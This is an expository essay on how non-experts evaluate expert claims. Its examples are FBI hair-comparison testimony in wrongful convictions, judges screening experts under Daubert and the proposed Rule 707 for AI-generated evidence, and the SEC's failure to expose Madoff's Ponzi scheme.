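These rates measure how often examiners overstated the evidence, not how often they linked a hair to the wrong person. An examiner could overstate the evidence about a hair that really was the defendant's. One calculation from FBI data put the error rate of visual hair comparison at 11.5%, so the comparisons probably had some value. The reviewers were also strict, counting a whole transcript as faulty for a single bad statement even if the examiner added a caveat. But the 450 faulty transcripts in the 2018 update contained more than 2,000 errors, too many to be occasional slips. Outsiders cannot check the reviewers' coding, because the FBI has never released the transcripts or the names of the cases.

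Examiners overstated their findings more in testimony than in laboratory reports. In the Stevens case, Scholberg's written report said only that the hair "could have originated from" the victim, and he mentioned the "unique pattern" only when he took the stand. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. They also point out that testimony is longer than a report, which leaves more room for mistakes, and that the reports may come from a different mix of cases, many of them settled by guilty pleas.

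More careful wording may not have protected defendants. In 61% of the state and local exoneration cases, the examiner had stayed within the limits the FBI now accepts, typically by calling hairs "similar" or "consistent". Cole and colleagues suggest that this language may be as damaging as overstatement. Their data cannot establish this, because they include no acquittals for comparison and cautious testimony was about as common in the Texas convictions. But they cite an experiment in which "match" and "similar in all microscopic characteristics" hurt the defence equally. If that result holds outside the laboratory, jurors took even cautious testimony as a strong claim.

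### Trials of people whom DNA later cleared

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, looked beyond hair and the FBI. They read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution and the defendant was convicted but later cleared by DNA testing. In 82 of the trials (60%), an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them. These 72 analysts came from 52 laboratories, medical practices or hospitals in 25 states, so a few bad individuals cannot account for the problem. Hair testimony was invalid in 25 of 65 trials (38%), close to the 39% that Cole and colleagues found, but the samples overlap, so the two results are not independent.

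Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid claims, and defence experts testified in only 19 of the trials.

All 137 trials ended in a wrongful conviction, 128 of them for crimes that included a sexual assault, and most took place in the 1980s. Garrett and Neufeld therefore say their figures cannot show how common invalid testimony was in trials generally, or how much it contributed to these verdicts. The sample also makes the defence look less effective than it was, because it excludes trials where a good cross-examination or a rival expert led to an acquittal. The FBI review has the same bias, since it covered only convictions.

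### Why nobody stopped it

To challenge an examiner's overstated testimony, a defence lawyer had to know it was overstated, and few people could have told them. FBI examiners generally treated a chance resemblance between two people's hair as rare. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit, including Scholberg, later said they had never been properly trained to say how often different people's hairs would appear to match. The FBI also ran two-week courses for several hundred state and local examiners. The Independent's *FBI Lab's woes cast a growing shadow* reports that the examiners who gave misleading testimony taught local examiners to do the same. Agreement from a local examiner they had trained would have been little further evidence that they were right, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who follow one another.

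Training does not fully explain the overstatement, because state and local examiners overstated much less often than the FBI examiners who taught them. But the error rate was 80% in the 15 cases where Cole and colleagues could confirm that the FBI had trained the state or local examiner.

Courts often refused to pay for defence experts, so many lawyers had to challenge the testimony alone. They usually established that a hair cannot identify someone as a fingerprint can, but a prosecutor could weaken that point with another question. At Michael Blair's murder trial in Texas in 1994, the examiner admitted that he could not say for certain whose hair he had looked at. The prosecutor then asked whether it was either Blair's or that of someone with "those exact same characteristics", and the examiner agreed. His answer sounds like strong evidence, but it would be true of any hair that resembled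 Blair's, however common the type. At two Chicago trials in the 1980s, defence experts did contradict the state's hair examiner, but the juries still convicted innocent men.

Jurors heard this testimony from a witness who worked for the FBI. Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) describes the 1980 trial of Santae Tribble, aged 17, for a murder in Washington. Several witnesses testified that he had been at his mother's home in Maryland. The prosecution presented a police informant and an FBI analyst who had examined hairs from the killer's stocking mask. The prosecutor told the jury there was one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. The jury convicted Tribble, and DNA testing later cleared him. Nobody can say how much the FBI's reputation contributed to the verdict. Experiments have not found that an expert's credentials consistently affect mock jurors, but the jurors in this trial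 had little else to go on when judging the claim.

Judges mostly left the matter to the jury. At Drew Whitley's murder trial in Pennsylvania in 1989, the examiner first said the hair fragments were too small to call consistent with Whitley's. Under questioning from the judge and the defence lawyer, she said they were consistent, and then that she would not go that far. She agreed that she could not say the hairs were his. The prosecutor nevertheless told the jury she had "no doubt" they came from Whitley. When the defence asked for a mistrial, the judge said he could not remember exactly what she had said and told the jurors to rely on their own recollection. DNA later showed the hairs came from someone else. Appeal courts rarely correct such errors, because they tend to defer to the trial judge and to treat errors as harmless.

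Examiners got no feedback after the verdict on whether the hair had been the defendant's. A conviction rested partly on the examiner's own testimony, so it didn't independently confirm that testimony, though it might have seemed to. An examiner could therefore be wrong throughout a career and still have an excellent record.

### How DNA testing supplied an answer

DNA testing broke this circle because it could check whether a hair came from the defendant without relying on an examiner's judgment of resemblance. Laboratories can test nuclear DNA from a hair's root or, if the root is missing, mitochondrial DNA from the shaft. Because people inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, maternal relatives share it. It is therefore better at ruling people out than at identifying them, but ruling someone out is enough to expose a false match. In six of Garrett and Neufeld's cases, DNA testing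 showed that hairs an examiner had called consistent with the defendant's belonged to someone else.

This outside check came late and covered few cases. Mitochondrial testing of hair became routine at the FBI by 2000, but the full review of earlier cases began only in 2012. A Justice Department task force had already re-examined cases involving 13 criticised FBI examiners, including Malone, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2014) found serious deficiencies in the task force's work. DNA testing also helps only if the criminal left biological material and somebody kept it. Garrett and Neufeld cite figures from 2002 showing that only 2% of police requests to crime laboratories were for DNA analysis. Shoe prints and bite marks usually have no equivalent test, so overstated testimony about them is much less likely to be discovered.

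A DNA test also isn't an outside check if the same untrustworthy person runs it. In 1990 Fred Zain told a Texas jury that he had tested DNA from the crime and that it could only have come from Gilbert Alejandro. An internal inquiry later concluded that Zain had, at best, compared partial results by eye. Tests by others excluded Alejandro as the source.

### How much of it was deception

Unlike Zain, most hair examiners probably did not claim results they did not have. An Australian hair examiner who met his FBI counterparts in the 1980s recalled their "almost robotic responses and belief in what they were doing". In *Forensic Testimony Archaeology*, Morgan's (2023) study of 732 wrongful convictions linked to forensic evidence, most of the errors in hair testimony conformed to the standards of the time. The National Institute of Justice summarises the results in *The Impact of False or Misleading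 Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023).

Scholars disagree about what those standards were. The FBI's 1984 handbook described hair comparison as "not positive evidence", and in 1985 the FBI hosted a symposium at which experts discussed how strong a claim an examiner could make. Garrett and Neufeld treat the symposium's guidance as the accepted standard, with "consistent with" as the strongest permissible claim. Cole and colleagues note that the FBI never formally adopted the guidance, and that some of the wording proposed there would count as an error today. An examiner could therefore have followed the laboratory's habits while ignoring readily available warnings. Many examiners may have sincerely believed that the hair was the defendant's and still known that their testimony went further than what they had written.

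Some examiners went further than overstating their results. In 1999 a reviewer found that Malone's testimony against John Huffington, another innocent man, matched his laboratory report but not the notes he had made at the microscope.

For comparison, the case of Joyce Gilchrist, an Oklahoma City police analyst, involved fabrication. In 1986 she testified that Curtis McCarty "was in fact there" at a murder. A defence expert who had read only her report told the jury that, according to it, none of the pubic hairs found on the victim were consistent with McCarty's. The jury still convicted him. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1988 because of her misconduct, but a second jury convicted him in 1989. In 2005 a court threw out that conviction too, because she had altered and fabricated laboratory reports. McCarty left prison in 2007, after 22 years. Gilchrist's notes from an FBI course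 suggest she had learned there to stress how rarely different people's hairs looked alike, so a fabricator and a sincere examiner could have told a jury much the same thing.

Even Gilchrist's fabrications took a long time to expose, but they left records that contradicted one another, and a single outsider could find the contradiction. Sincere overstatement may be harder to catch. The examiner's notes are honest, and the two hairs do look alike. Colleagues who repeat the comparison will probably agree, and they have no reason to report anything. The threat of punishment, which worked well on the paid liars in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, does little to deter someone who believes the claim. A juror who correctly judged the examiner to be sincere would have had one more reason to believe the testimony.

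Sincere experts may be easier to correct once somebody shows them the problem. In 1990 Mark Moriyama told the California jury trying Glenn Payne that the odds against two hairs turning up by chance were 129,600 to one. Almost 20 years later, after Payne had spent 15 years in prison, Moriyama repudiated the figure and said he would now testify only that the hairs could have come from the victim and Payne.

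## Judges screening expert evidence, and the proposal to extend the screen to machines

The judges in the hair cases mostly let examiners testify and left jurors to decide what the testimony was worth. But when one side objects to the other's expert, a judge can examine the proposed testimony before trial and exclude it if it is too unreliable for jurors to hear. Lawyers call a judge in this role a gatekeeper. Few judges are scientists, so the gatekeeper faces much the same knowledge gap as the jurors. Screening can help only if judges have an easier question to answer than jurors do, or are better at answering it.

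### From general acceptance to tested methods

The oldest American test for screening expert evidence comes from a case about lie detection. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted an expert to testify that he had passed a deception test based on blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court refused because physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept the deception test. For decades afterwards, many courts screened new techniques by asking whether the relevant field accepted them.

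A judge can apply the Frye test without understanding the science, by finding out whether scientists generally accept the technique. But the test can exclude a sound technique that is too new to be generally accepted, and strict use of it would have kept out DNA evidence in its early years. It can also admit an unsound technique that is popular with the people who practise it, as hair comparison was.

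The Supreme Court replaced the test in federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on an anti-nausea drug, and lower courts had excluded their experts for using methods that the field did not generally accept. The Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid, and suggested several things to consider:

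- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

In a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the Court told judges to focus on an expert's methods and not on the conclusions. It also called the inquiry "a flexible one", so judges need not treat these factors as a checklist. The Court softened the distinction between methods and conclusions in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which an electrician blamed PCBs for his lung cancer. It held that judges may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tyre analyst who had diagnosed a defect largely by looking at and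 feeling a burst tyre. The Court extended the judge's screening duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence puts these requirements in writing. Since December 2023, the side offering an expert has had to show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that one reason for the change was that many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

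The amendment also shifted the reliability requirement from how the expert applied the method to the opinion the expert drew from it. An examiner who compared two hairs carefully and then called them a unique match might have satisfied the old version but should fail the new one. Under the notes to the amendment, forensic experts should not claim certainty when their method is subjective.

### Asking about the method instead of the claim

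*Updated Review of the Evidence Supporting the Medical and Legal Use*, an article about brain-scan software, describes the task of judges who apply Daubert as keeping out expert opinions too unreliable to deserve consideration. The judges do not have to decide whether an expert is right.

Checking a method's error rate can be much easier for a non-expert than checking its conclusion. Suppose an examiner says that a hair came from the defendant. To check this directly, the judge would need a microscope and years of practice. But the judge can ask whether anyone has given examiners hairs of known origin and counted their mistakes. If examiners looked at 200 pairs of hairs from different people and called 20 of the pairs indistinguishable, their false-match rate was 10%, which the judge can see without knowing any biology. The judge can also draw a conclusion if nobody has run such a test. An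 error rate is a track record for a method. Jurors can rarely get the track records that Goldman recommended, but a judge can refuse to admit the testimony until somebody produces one.

Error rates can still mislead. Suppose face-recognition software wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. If police compare a photograph of a burglar with one suspect, a false match is unlikely. If they search a database of a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a judge must also ask how the police used the software and whether it was tested in similar conditions.

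*Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* points out that Daubert made the judge's job harder by requiring judges to understand scientific claims and the methods behind them, whereas under Frye they could rely on what scientists accepted. The majority was confident that judges could do this, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected. He agreed that judges had some duty to screen experts, but he did not think the rules required or allowed them to become "amateur scientists". The majority had linked testing to falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong. Rehnquist wrote that he did not know what this meant and suspected that some other federal judges would not either.

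### How well judges screen

Rehnquist's suspicion proved correct, at least for state judges. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of 400 state court judges on the Daubert factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. They did better on peer review and general acceptance.

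The error-rate result is more worrying because judges can't easily assess a method without knowing how often it fails, whereas they could do without a philosophical definition of science. But the survey may understate what judges can do in court, because one who explains "error rate" badly in a telephone interview might still understand a lawyer who says that examiners got 20 of 200 comparisons wrong.

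In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff had judges read a description of an expert's research. The research was either sound or had one of the flaws later used in the juror experiments: no control group, a confound or possible experimenter bias. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the research nor peer review made a difference.

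These judges were strict, but strictness alone does not raise the proportion of sound science that jurors hear. If the judges screened 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones, they would admit about 17 of each. Jurors would hear much less bad science, but it would still be half of what they heard. In their defence, the judges may have objected to something other than the research design. For example, a judge who thought jurors needed no expert on the subject would exclude sound and flawed studies alike.

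Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did and were less impressed by the study with a confound, but they were no better at spotting a missing control group or experimenter bias. Mock jurors noticed only the missing control group, so a trained judge could catch a confound that jurors would miss, but both might miss experimenter bias.

Courts screened expert evidence more after Daubert. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998, and found that judges in the later survey were more likely to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's study of published court opinions, in which the likelihood that an expert's reliability came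 into question rose from 68% to 71% in the four years before Daubert to between 76% and 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable, but these findings do not establish that they excluded the right ones.

Krafka and colleagues also cite research suggesting that judges still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer factors. That may be sensible for a judge who cannot evaluate an error rate, but it brings back the weaknesses of the Frye test.

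There is also a risk that a judge may admit a weak study in the belief that jurors will see through it, and that jurors may then believe it because the judge admitted it. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges' decisions to admit the evidence correlated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate science, and how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts could expose flaws. Jurors seem to trust evidence more because a judge has admitted it. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, telling mock jurors that the judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, presumably because they had already assumed it.

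Alternatively, Rule 706 allows federal judges to appoint their own expert, whom neither side has chosen for a favourable opinion, though they have rarely done so. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show the implants caused the immune and connective-tissue diseases at issue in the lawsuits. A court-appointed expert has no client to please, which removes an important source of bias, but the judge still has to choose one without knowing the field. Neutrality also doesn't help when a whole profession shares a mistake, so a court that appointed an independent hair examiner in 1985 might well have heard the same overstatements.

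### Checks that need no science

Some problems with expert evidence are easy to find without scientific knowledge. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings), the state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The challengers' lawyers looked for one of the articles and could not find it. Hancock then explained that he had used an AI model, GPT-4o, to help draft the declaration and had not noticed that it had invented references. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration, even assuming that his mistake was innocent and his main points were accurate.

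Anyone can do an outside check like this, but it only tests whether the references are correct. An expert can cite every study correctly and still misdescribe them all, and Hancock may have been right about deepfakes despite his citation errors.

The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's article *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston. The day before the plaintiffs' lawyers were due to question an engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M, they found ChatGPT output among 14,000 pages of documents. The engineer then handed over about 350 pages of chat history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury heard about his use of AI, returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. We can't know how much the chats influenced the jurors, but recognizing that he had started from the conclusion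 required no engineering expertise.

A chat history is partly a record of an expert's method, so a judge applying Daubert might want to see it. In a separate case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an expert's prompts disclosed on that ground. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies if an expert relies on an AI tool to reach an opinion, but it may not apply if there is no expert. For example, a police officer could run a photograph through face-recognition software and tell the jury who it matched, without knowing anything about how the software works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a more extreme example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

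The advisory committee proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. An earlier *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the text as published for comment. The proposed rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers "without an expert witness" and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

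The main argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid scrutiny by replacing an expert with a program. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal for this reason, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The committee also worried that a program may have flaws that are hard to detect and that nobody can cross-examine it. It doubted that existing restrictions on hearsay (second-hand statements offered as true) would apply to software. Bellin apparently disagrees, since his article's title refers to a "hearsay solution".

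Lawyers who have tried to challenge such software say it needs stronger scrutiny. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in American public defence about face recognition, gunshot detection and software that interprets mixed DNA samples. The interviewees found judges and jurors uncritical of these tools, and had trouble finding and paying for experts who could assess them. Several complained that when a judge let them examine a tool rigorously, prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence. A company might do this to hide a flaw or to protect a trade secret. Either way, the court never finds out whether the tool works, and the next defendant has to start again. The interviewees were all on one side of the dispute, so we can't tell from their accounts how often the tools are wrong.

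Rule 707 would not cover every use of such tools. Many police departments treat a face-recognition match as an investigative lead and do not offer it as evidence. If the lead results in an arrest and then a guilty plea, a judge may never have reason to screen the software.

Some opponents thought the rule premature because they saw no problem yet for it to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. This worry is reasonable, because a rule that sets conditions for using a machine without an expert also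 confirms that a party may do so. Others wanted standards written specifically for machines, but the committee rejected that idea because AI evidence would then face different standards with and without an expert.

Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May the committee declined to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. It also says a party must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

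Under the committee's draft guidance, a judge should usually exclude an AI system's output if no expert can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the output could overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The judge could then admit the output because the system had passed an outcome test, even though nobody understood its reasoning. The decision would depend mostly on error rates, a factor that only 4% of the judges in the Gatowski survey clearly understood.

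The guidance would help judges somewhat by listing what to examine: whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it. The last two questions would catch many misleading error rates. The committee also suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. This warning might not work, since a judge's instructions made no difference in the mock trial with invalid hair testimony.

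The committee heard from outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft has the same problem, because it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That would seem to include a satnav estimating an arrival time.

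The rule may never take effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not do so for more than three years. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Ontario has gone further, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The province's Civil Rules Committee has sent its attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, and would leave judges to decide whether the result is reliable.

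## The Madoff fraud and how financial frauds come to light

A judge screening an expert mostly works with what the two sides bring to court, but a financial regulator can demand a firm's records, question its staff and ask other institutions whether the records are true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had these powers over Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker who ran a Ponzi scheme worth billions of dollars. The SEC received warnings about him for 16 years but had not exposed him when he confessed in December 2008.

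The operator of a Ponzi scheme claims to invest people's money but pays withdrawals out of what other investors have put in. Suppose ten people each hand over $100,000, and a year later the operator reports a 15% profit that he never made. Each investor's statement now shows $115,000. If two of them withdraw, he pays out $230,000 and has $770,000 left to cover the $920,000 shown on the other eight statements. Anyone who withdraws gets paid in full, so the scheme passes this outcome test until too many people withdraw at once. That happened to Madoff during the financial crisis of 2008. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

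### What Madoff said he was doing

Madoff said he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He would buy 30 to 35 large American stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of 100 big companies. He would also buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price, and sell call options, which give someone else the right to buy at a fixed price. The puts limit the fund's losses, and selling the calls helps pay for the puts. In return, the fund gives up any gain above the calls' fixed price.

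Suppose the stocks are worth $100, the put lets the fund sell them at $96, and the call lets its buyer buy them at $104. Leaving aside dividends and the cost of the options, the fund loses $4 if the stocks fall to $85 and gains $4 if they rise to $115. Between $96 and $104, it gains or loses as much as the stocks do. Other firms did use strategies like this. These strategies produced steadier results than the market, but still tended to lose money when the market fell.

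Madoff's reported results did not follow this pattern. Harry Markopolos, whose firm had sold a similar product, analysed them in a presentation he gave the SEC in 2000 and sent again in 2001 (SEC, *Requested Files*, 2001). The S&P 500, a broader index, fell in 26 of 87 months, while Madoff reported only three losing months. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. The correlation between his returns and the market was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means they move in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Markopolos later told Congress that he would have expected between 0.3 and 0.6, according to *The Rat Without Tail*.

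One investor told Markopolos that Madoff had moved entirely into cash just before the market fell in 1998, and again in December 1999. That timing would explain how Madoff avoided some losses, but not the 2.72% gain he reported for January 2000, when the index fell by 5.09% and cash was earning only about half a percent a month.

### The options that did not exist

Markopolos also argued that too few options existed for Madoff's strategy. On 2 May 2000, traders on the Chicago Board Options Exchange held 102,745 call contracts on the S&P 100. The index closed that day at 776.75, and each contract covered 100 times that value, or $77,675 worth of stock. Together, the contracts covered about $8 billion.

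According to Madoff's marketing material, his call options covered the full value of his stocks. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed at least $3 billion to $7 billion.

| Money in the strategy | Call contracts needed | Share of all contracts held on 2 May 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% |

Journalists believed Madoff had $12 billion by March 2001. Even at $3 billion he would have held more than a third of the market, and Markopolos thought other traders would have noticed and taken advantage of him long before that.

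This argument took an expert to construct, because most people would not know that exchanges publish the number of outstanding contracts. But an SEC lawyer who knew nothing about options could have checked it by looking up the figures and redoing the multiplication. The argument therefore narrowed the knowledge gap in a way that Goldman's esoteric statements do not.

One step still needed expertise, because Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, and those contracts would not appear in the exchange's figures. Jayanth Varma, who teaches finance, notes that Markopolos addressed this in a later submission. Markopolos argued that private trades on that scale would have exceeded the limits banks set on their dealings with any one party, and he asked the SEC to confirm the trades with the banks. Varma considers the argument about exchange-traded options valid too.

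The argument showed that Madoff was not doing what he said, but not that he was running a Ponzi scheme. He might have been making real profits illegally. His firm also had a large business handling share orders for other brokers, and a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order can buy first and profit when the order pushes up the price, which is called front-running. In his presentation, Markopolos raised the possibility that Madoff was exploiting his customers' orders in this way, and conceded that he had "no hard evidence of fraud". Asking whether the trades had taken place would have helped to settle the matter, because front-running requires real trades.

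### Sixteen years of warnings

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reviewed the agency's record after Madoff confessed. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) lists six substantive complaints, counting three versions of Markopolos's complaint as one.

| Year | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff's | An unregistered company offered "100%" safe investments and placed all the money through Madoff |
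| 2000, 2001, 2005 | Markopolos | The returns were impossible, and by 2005 he called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
| 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce the returns, which had not followed the market for over ten years |
| 2004 | Emails between staff at another investment firm, which SEC examiners came across | Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed |
| 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff was secretive and might be running a massive scheme, so the investor had withdrawn over $5 million |
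| 2006, 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's money with his firm's and kept two sets of records |

The SEC responded with three examinations, in which staff inspect a firm's records, and two investigations, which can lead to legal action. It examined Madoff and investigated his associate in 1992. Two teams, one from Washington and one from New York, examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005. The New York office opened an investigation after Markopolos's 2005 submission.

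In 1992 the SEC suspected the associate was running a Ponzi scheme, then learned that Madoff made all the investment decisions. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not pursue the matter further. Kotz says staff did not seem to have considered that Madoff might have repaid those customers with other clients' money.

### The missing expertise

The SEC often assigned people who did not know the subject. The attorney who did most of the work on the investigation after Markopolos's 2005 submission had recently left law school and been at the agency for 19 months, according to Benefits Canada. She had never led an investigation. In testimony released by the SEC, she said nobody had told her why she got the case, but that a senior colleague knew she had time.

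The Washington and New York examiners had little experience of checking whether an investment manager's returns were real. Other SEC staff did this regularly, but neither team asked them for help. The New York team recognised that it needed someone who understood options, but it delayed its examination considerably to wait for one particular examiner and did not ask whether another office could lend it someone with that knowledge.

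The Washington team chose to look for front-running because its members knew about it. They also had some grounds for the choice, since the SEC's enforcement division had passed on a tip alleging front-running, which would have explained the steady profits. But the hedge fund manager whose complaint had reached the team months earlier had not mentioned front-running. He had asked whether the options trades were possible and why the returns did not follow the market. An SEC manager discussed these questions with him by telephone after the team had written its plan, but the plan did not change. The New York team also focused on front-running, and on whether Madoff was giving favoured clients the best trades.

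In both lines of inquiry, the examiners assumed that Madoff was trading. They could have spent years comparing the times of his trades with those of customers' orders without asking whether the trades were real.

### The checks nobody finished

Expertise would have helped SEC staff see why Madoff's returns were implausible, but they could have exposed him without it. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) records how many shares each financial firm holds, and the National Securities Clearing Corporation records the trades it settles between brokers. The SEC could have asked either one for its records and compared them with what Madoff told clients.

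The SEC came close to checking Madoff's trading with an outside source several times. In 1992 the examiners wanted the Depository Trust Company's records but got them from Madoff himself, so the records were not an independent check. The Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated brokers, for trading data, but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review.

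In 2005 the New York team asked Barclays, a bank that Madoff said cleared trades in London, about his trading. Barclays replied that his account had no recent activity. It referred the SEC to a British affiliate that also dealt with his firm, but nobody contacted the affiliate. During the later investigation, staff asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European institutions he claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it.

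After Madoff's arrest, the inspector general hired consultants to compare Madoff's documents with DTC's records. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives the results for 14 stocks on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed that Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in them, most of which probably belonged to his legitimate business. Documents he had sent to one client, Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares held for that client alone, almost 400 times as many.

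The check was slightly harder than it sounds. On some days Madoff told Fairfield that all its money was in US Treasury bills, which he could have held at foreign institutions that did not answer to the SEC. An examiner who chose one of those dates would have found no missing shares. Madoff also claimed to trade in Europe before American markets opened, and an examiner could dismiss that claim only by knowing how little trading takes place there at that hour. The consultants concluded that a comparison would have raised a serious warning and that further questions would probably have exposed the fraud. Still, to try the check, the examiners needed to know only that the records existed, and the Washington team knew that when it drafted its letter.

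Some investors also made checks that were less independent than they seemed. To verify Madoff's performance, one had trading statements sent straight to the bank that held its assets, but Madoff's own brokerage produced those statements. Markopolos also heard that Madoff had refused to let a London firm send in accountants from one of the six biggest auditors, saying that only his brother could audit him. The firm invested more than $200 million anyway.

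### How Madoff steered the examiners

When examiners found contradictions, they usually asked Madoff to explain them. He told the New York team that he had stopped using options in January 2004, which apparently ended their interest in options. Yet his firm had sent Fairfield confirmations of index options trades in 2005. The examiners had a list of his clients but did not contact any, partly because they thought they might face legal liability. Madoff also told them he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When they asked how he carried out his trades, he gave vague answers, which they relied on.

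Madoff became angry and agitated when the examiners asked for certain documents. The inspector general's review suggests that they needed training to interpret such behaviour. Such training would probably not have helped much, since in research on lie detection, people who judge a speaker's manner are barely more accurate than chance, and an honest broker might also lose his temper with inspectors. The three different answers about the number of clients were better evidence, because they could not all be true.

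Madoff's reputation may also have helped him. He had served on SEC advisory committees, and his brokerage business was well known. Kotz found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff influenced anyone working on the inquiries, or that senior officials interfered. It is harder to tell how much his reputation made staff more willing to accept poor answers.

The SEC's inquiries found no fraud, which improved Madoff's reputation with investors. When people hesitated to give him money, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm. Investors who relied on this had no way of knowing that the SEC had never checked his trades.

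### Why the SEC did not believe Markopolos

The SEC's New York office took one day to reject Markopolos's 2001 submission, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). When he submitted again in 2005, staff expressed disbelief almost immediately and turned down his offers of more evidence. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

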